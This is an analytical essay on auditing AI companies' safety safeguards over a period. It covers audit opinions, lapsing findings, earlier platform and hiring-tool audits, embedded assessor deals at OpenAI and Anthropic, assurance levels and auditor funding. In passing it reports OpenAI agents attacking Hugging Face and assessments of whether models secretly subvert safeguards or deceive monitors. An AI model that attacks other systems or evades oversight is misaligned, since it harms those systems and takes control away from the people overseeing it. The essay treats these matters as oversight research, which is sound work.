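An opinion on April to September doesn't extend to October. The IAASB and the PCAOB both explain that conditions may change and people may stop following the procedures. A reader can still use the record to estimate the risk. If the company has not fixed its release process and outages begin about once every 180 days, the chance that another begins in October is about 16%. But an auditor would not sign that estimate, which is a rough guess from one event.

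The auditor has to consider events up to the date of the report. If the company replaces its classifier on 20 October and the auditor signs on 15 November, the report should mention the replacement. After signing, the auditor has no duty to keep checking.

Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse when their conditions change. Each finding would also specify which changes require a new review, and any such change would flag or downgrade the finding until someone had reviewed it. The researchers point to information security and aviation, where certificates already depend on continuing to meet the requirements, but acknowledge that AI systems may change far more often.

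The proposal would prevent a common misuse of audit reports, in which a company keeps advertising a result for a system it has replaced. It works best for conditions that software can check, such as the threshold or the list of routes. It would be less reliable in other cases:

- The company may not know that a condition has changed. Nobody noticed the outage on the partner interface, so a rule that relied on the company to report changes would have left the finding in force for all nine days.
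- A new jailbreak can make a finding on recall obsolete when the company has changed nothing.
- A company that repairs its classifier would lose its finding, which gives it a reason to delay the repair or to argue that the change is too small to count.

The word "lapse" also blurs the difference between a finding and its current use. A finding that the classifier checked every conversation on the main app from April to September will still be true in ten years, but the reason to rely on it for the current service expires. Auditors should therefore keep the dated finding and attach a separate status for current use, which ends on a fixed date or when a listed condition changes, whichever comes first. After an urgent repair, the status could stay in place for two weeks while the auditor tests the repair. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a public tracker of recent audit conclusions, which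 would be a good place to show the status.

### A model opinion and a weak one

A model opinion on the example service could read:

> We examined the company's safeguards against biological misuse on the main app and the partner interface from day 1 to day 180, and sought reasonable assurance. Chat model A served users until day 120 and chat model B from day 121. The company excluded use by its own staff. We give no conclusion on the claim that the classifier caught at least 95% of dangerous conversations on each route. We read 3,000 conversations that it had allowed and found no violations, but its recall could still be as low as 35%. After chat model B arrived, the classifier's score on the weekly test fell from 99% to 88%. In our opinion, the four controls were suitably designed and operated effectively throughout the period, in all material respects, with three exceptions. First, the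 classifier checked no conversations on the partner interface from day 71 to day 79. It missed 10,000 conversations, or 5% of that route's total, while the company's claim allowed 0.1%. Seven contained requests for dangerous help, but we found no usable instructions in the replies. Second, the weekly test did not cover the partner interface, so it could not reveal this outage. Third, reviewers decided three of 60 sampled cases late, so as many as 12.4% of all cases may have been late, above our limit of 10%. The partner declined to give us its message counts, so we checked the company's figures against billing records. The public version of this report omits two attack methods, which do not affect our conclusions. We give no conclusion about any later period, and these findings do not extend to the current service if the company has since added a route or changed the chat model, classifier,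 threshold or release process.

A weak opinion based on the same evidence could read:

> We reviewed the company's biology safeguards. In our opinion, they are robust and substantially comply with the company's safety policy. The classifier checked 99.9% of conversations, and we found no violations in the 3,000 allowed conversations we read. Management has resolved a small number of minor exceptions. Customers can be confident that the service is safe.

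Every number in the weak opinion is correct, but the two would leave readers with very different impressions:

| Weak opinion | Model opinion | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier checked 99.9% of conversations | It missed 5% on the partner interface | The average for the whole service hides the outage |
| No violations in 3,000 conversations | No conclusion on recall | A clean sample looks like proof that the classifier works |
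| "Substantial compliance" | A result and a limit for each exception | The reader can't tell how far the company fell short |
| "Minor exceptions", now resolved | The days, the route and the number of conversations | The reader has to trust the auditor's view of what is minor |
| "The service is safe" | Dates, versions, exclusions and conditions | The reader may apply the opinion to a service that has changed |

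The IAASB warns that imprecise descriptions of the criteria may mislead readers, and gives "substantial compliance" as an example. An auditor working under the Illinois Act will have to use similar words, because the Act's test is whether a developer "has substantially complied". The auditor can still make the report as informative as the model opinion by giving the route, dates and number of conversations for each deviation.

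## Auditor independence, access and the record of earlier audits

An auditor could write the model opinion on the example service only if the company opened its complete logs and let the auditor report the nine-day outage publicly. A company has reasons to resist both. Regulators have tried periodic audits of Facebook's privacy programme, Europe's largest online platforms and hiring software in New York City. The European audits have worked best, because lawmakers wrote the duties and the auditors had to publish a conclusion on each one. The other two mostly failed. Facebook's assessor relied on the company's account of itself, and in New York hardly anyone checked whether audits took place.

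### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges that Facebook had deceived its users about privacy. The order required an independent professional to assess the company's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The assessor had to certify that the controls gave reasonable assurance that users' information was protected, and that they had done so throughout the reporting period. As written, the order required a period audit much like the one in the example.

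The accounting firm PwC assessed the programme for 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017 and concluded that the controls had operated effectively throughout. During that period, in December 2015, *The Guardian* reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica held data collected through a quiz app on Facebook. About 270,000 people had installed the app, but it also collected data about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Facebook asked the app's developer and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and accepted their assurances that they had done so. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress in 2018 that accepting those assurances had been a mistake.

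The transfer alone does not prove PwC's opinion wrong. The developer began collecting the data in 2014, before the two years the opinion covered, and Facebook restricted apps' access to friends' data in 2015. But Facebook responded to the discovery within that period. If a company learns that a developer has passed on users' data and doesn't check that the data has been deleted, its control over developers is weak, and the opinion should have addressed that weakness.

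The assessment failed mainly because of its criteria and evidence. PwC judged the privacy programme as Facebook's management had described it. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy 'Audits' under FTC Orders* (2018), the lawyer Megan Gray criticised how heavily such assessments could rest on a company's own assertions. Newspapers had first reported the incident 14 months before the assessment period ended, so PwC did not need Facebook to disclose it. An assessor who compared press reports with the company's incident records would have known to ask about it.

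Enforcement was slow as well. The FTC did not confirm that it was investigating until March 2018, after new press reports about Cambridge Analytica. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accepted a stricter order. The assessor must now gather facts, draw samples and run tests independently, and must not rely primarily on what management asserts.

### The European platform audits

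The first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act became public in late 2024. EY audited Facebook, Instagram and several Google services, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Several platforms received a negative overall opinion even though they passed on most individual duties, because under the Commission's rules a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. Readers therefore learn very little from the overall opinion, as with an adverse opinion under the PCAOB's rules for financial controls. The conclusions on individual duties are more useful because they show which duty the platform failed and what the auditor recommended.

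An auditor's conclusions are only as demanding as the benchmarks behind them. The Act sets no numerical benchmarks, so each platform gives its auditor the ones it already uses to monitor itself. An auditor who adopts them may end up checking whether the platform met its own targets. This matters most for the duty to reduce serious risks to society, because a platform could carry out every measure it planned and still leave the risk largely unchanged.

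Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warned before the first reports appeared that traditional audit firms would standardise the work. They feared that tight timetables and layers of subcontracting would displace more ambitious ways of examining algorithms. The benchmark problem makes their forecast plausible, because a firm can defend a count of late notices to users much more easily than a judgement about whether a recommendation system harms teenagers.

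It is hard to say how much the audits have changed what platforms do. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before any audit report existed. The audits at least put failures on record, and platforms have to respond publicly to the auditors' recommendations. The weakest step in the audits is setting the criteria for judging compliance.

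### New York's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has required an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools within the year before an employer uses them. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each rate by the most-selected group's rate. If a tool advances 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool.

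In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. An employer whose software ranks candidates for a human recruiter may decide that it doesn't need an audit. Outsiders can't tell such an employer from one that is ignoring the law, which is why the researchers called the result "null compliance".

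The State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The city relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them, so the small number of complaints was weak evidence of compliance, just as an empty incident register is weak evidence that an AI company's safeguards work.

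New York's regime failed first because employers could set its scope for themselves, and then because it was poorly enforced. The audits also measure less than their yearly schedule suggests, because an auditor may pool results from several employers that use the same tool, and the published ratio may then not describe any one of them.

### OpenAI's four assessors

AI laboratories have begun to let outsiders work inside the company. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic promised to embed evaluators among its staff, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The main terms, many of them quoted at length by thezvi,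 differ considerably:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Extent | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information |
| METR | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success | One training run, with a broader assessment of monitoring still under negotiation | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
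| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of whether trained models behave as intended | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Findings as the work proceeds, but mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Assessing the third claim is the closest any of the agreements comes to a period audit. To make it one, Apollo would need start and end dates, a full list of internal sessions, and a sample of those that OpenAI's monitors did not flag. OpenAI's description of the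 first stage mentions monitoring systems and flagged behaviours, but not unflagged sessions.

METR will also look back over time, using records from a whole training run. But it will examine how the model behaved rather than whether staff carried out their controls. Transluce reviews pre-release evaluations, and Goodfire's work is closer to technical help than to auditing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. The first assessments cover models in training and internal use, however, so none of the four firms would be likely to discover that a biology classifier had been off for nine days on a partner interface. thezvi similarly objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

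Access is more limited than Altman's phrase implied. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the restrictions the article describes come from the published terms.

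Although interviews are weak evidence by an auditor's standards, full access to records does not replace them, because auditors learn from staff which records to ask for. An engineer might mention over lunch that a monitor was down for most of August, when nothing in the documents would have led the auditor to check.

Apollo has unusual terms for this case. It can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are useful because a reader would at least learn that something was missing, but they don't help if the engineer never speaks to Apollo.

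OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, says the assessors will have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims under test. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him, calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company is quietly walking back. Korbak has his own quarrel with OpenAI, but the agreements support him on the narrower point that assessors get less access than employees, since they provide for a six-week engagement with approved contacts and no Slack.

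### Control over what assessors publish

In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that evaluators should publish key findings without such control. One of the two people said that by 8 October Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have changed.

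Anthropic told Reuters this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Anthropic's statement that it reserves approval over new firms' reports is a significant concession, because those firms are least able to resist pressure.

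The companies worry, with reason, that an evaluator who sees how a model is trained could carry that knowledge to a rival. They discussed having staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. But a trade secret may also be the evidence a reader needs to judge a risk, as another person told Reuters. One example is the exact threshold at which a classifier blocks a request.

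In earlier evaluations, developers had some control over what assessors published. METR (2026) disclosed that its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was done under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR worked unpaid on its later assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. The second arrangement is better because the assessor had final approval.

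A developer can also influence an audit without having a veto. METR and Redwood Research planned two days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they would have drawn conclusions from an incomplete set. The researchers stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's feedback led them to remove nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

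*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes contract terms, agreed in advance, that cover access, security, independence and legal protection. The terms would allow security measures such as company-managed devices, escorted visits and logs of what the evaluator does. The paper warns that too much company control over evaluators' notes or records could undermine the assessment. Activity logs pose a similar problem because a list of every file an auditor opens shows the company where the auditor is looking. One remedy would be to let only the company's security team see the log unless it suspects a leak.

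### Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. The partnership is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

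Accenture already had a large stake in Anthropic's success. The previous December, Anthropic (2025) had announced a partnership in which the two formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. On the day of the September announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter setting minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Accenture plainly does not meet one condition reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developers.

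A large consulting firm can hire quickly, and it knows how businesses use AI, which a small research laboratory may not. But if Faculty reported that Claude's safeguards had failed for three months, Accenture's clients might postpone their Claude projects. Faculty could keep its evaluators separate from the people who sell those projects, though outsiders find such separation hard to verify. That is why American rules for listed companies forbid an accounting firm to have a material business relationship with a client whose accounts it audits.

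Most of the tasks Anthropic lists for Accenture are evaluations. Anthropic also says embedded evaluators could verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments. That would be a period audit if the evaluators fixed the dates, controls and records in advance. Anthropic says many details are still being worked out, including what evaluators may see and how they should report.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

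The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues offer a way to compare these arrangements. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, rise with the auditor's access and time:

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the company's documents | Differences between the documents and what staff do, and systems the company has not disclosed |
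| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Careless practice, favourable results picked out of many, and policies that staff don't follow | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the auditor's monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

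At level 1, an auditor of the example service would read that the classifier covers every route and largely take the company's word for it. At level 2, the auditor would check that statement against the logs and find the nine-day outage, if the audit covered the partner interface. At level 3, the auditor would have continuous monitoring and the authority to look anywhere, and could catch the outage while it was happening. Level 4 is for a company that might forge the logs, and it adds hardware that authenticates the records, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues envisage it for uses as demanding as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

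An audit does not reach a higher level just by covering a longer period. PwC's assessment of Facebook covered two years, but it resembled a level 1 audit in relying on management's description.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was also close to level 1. OpenAI gave it access to the final model and a version without guardrails, and answered a questionnaire. Apollo's four months at OpenAI had some features of level 2, such as access to internal records and conversations with staff. But a level 2 auditor interviews people across safety, security, policy and product, and covers the company's practices more broadly than Apollo's four claims do. Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026, so the Apollo agreement suggests that practice is somewhat behind their forecast.

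Each higher level requires stricter independence. Level 1 requires ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. At level 2, auditors need several sources of revenue and must observe waiting periods before moving between audit work and the industry. At level 3, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit, so Accenture's present arrangement with Anthropic would not qualify, regardless of how much access its evaluators had.

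### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 covers the conditions under which outside evaluators work, not how confident they can be. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI (about 30 business days) and Apollo's four months (more than 80) would both meet its guideline of 20 business days. METR and Redwood had six days on site for the Hugging Face investigation.

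AEF-1 has clear limits as a standard for period audits. An evaluator with proper access and a full month could satisfy it by testing a model once, without checking whether any control worked from April to September. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which applied AEF-1 to twelve publicly documented evaluation projects, notes that the standard was designed for third-party evaluations of developers' systems and fitted some of the projects imperfectly. Its assessments of access and independence relied only on outward signs, because the contracts were private. Customers who want to know whether an AI evaluator was free to publish have the same problem, and the simplest solution is for the evaluator to publish the contract's terms on scope, access and redaction with the report.

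### Who pays the auditor

Facebook paid PwC, the European platforms pay their auditors, and Anthropic pays Accenture. This arrangement puts the cost on the company that creates the risk, and it can start at once. Anthropic says it pays directly because the work is urgent. Direct payment also brings in a lot of money. A billion dollars over five years would cover about 200 level 2 audits a year at $1 million each.

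The drawback is that an auditor who reports bad news may lose next year's contract. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits of industrial plants in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants in the ordinary system chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had someone repeat a sample of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

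The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changing who paid the auditors. Re-measuring a smokestack's emissions is also much easier than re-testing a classifier as it ran in June. Even so, the result is a strong argument against letting a company both choose and pay its auditor.

An auditor can instead rely on donations. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic was discussing having METR do embedded evaluation at METR's own expense. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Donors may also lose interest or have too little money for yearly audits of every large developer. An unpaid auditor also still depends on access, as the drafting of the Hugging Face report showed. Rumman Chowdhury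 of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

A third option is a common fund that all large developers pay into. Anthropic says that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate problems, and distributing it is probably harder. If each developer still picks its auditor and the fund only pays the invoice, auditors will keep trying to please developers. The fund would have to assign the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Developers might then object that an assigned auditor lacks the skills or works for a competitor, and someone would need the authority to overrule them. If the fund is voluntary, a developer that dislikes its auditor can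 also stop contributing.

Governments could fund audits from taxes, as Britain funds its AI Security Institute. A public body doesn't need the developer's business and may see secret information about threats. But its budget and priorities can change after an election, it competes with AI companies for the same specialists, and taxpayers would pay for what developers arguably should. Insurers such as AIUC could also pay, at least where the risk is of ordinary losses.

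For audits that the law requires, the strongest arguments favor a compulsory fund that assigns auditors. The American accounting system has only part of this arrangement. Listed companies pay a fee that supports the PCAOB, which inspects audit firms, but each company still hires its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation, and call for urgent exploration of other ways to pay auditors. Until a legislature creates such a fund, a developer could reduce the conflict of interest by signing a fixed-fee contract for several years that it can't cancel in response to the auditor's findings. The developer would still have chosen the auditor, so readers would need to know who else had applied.
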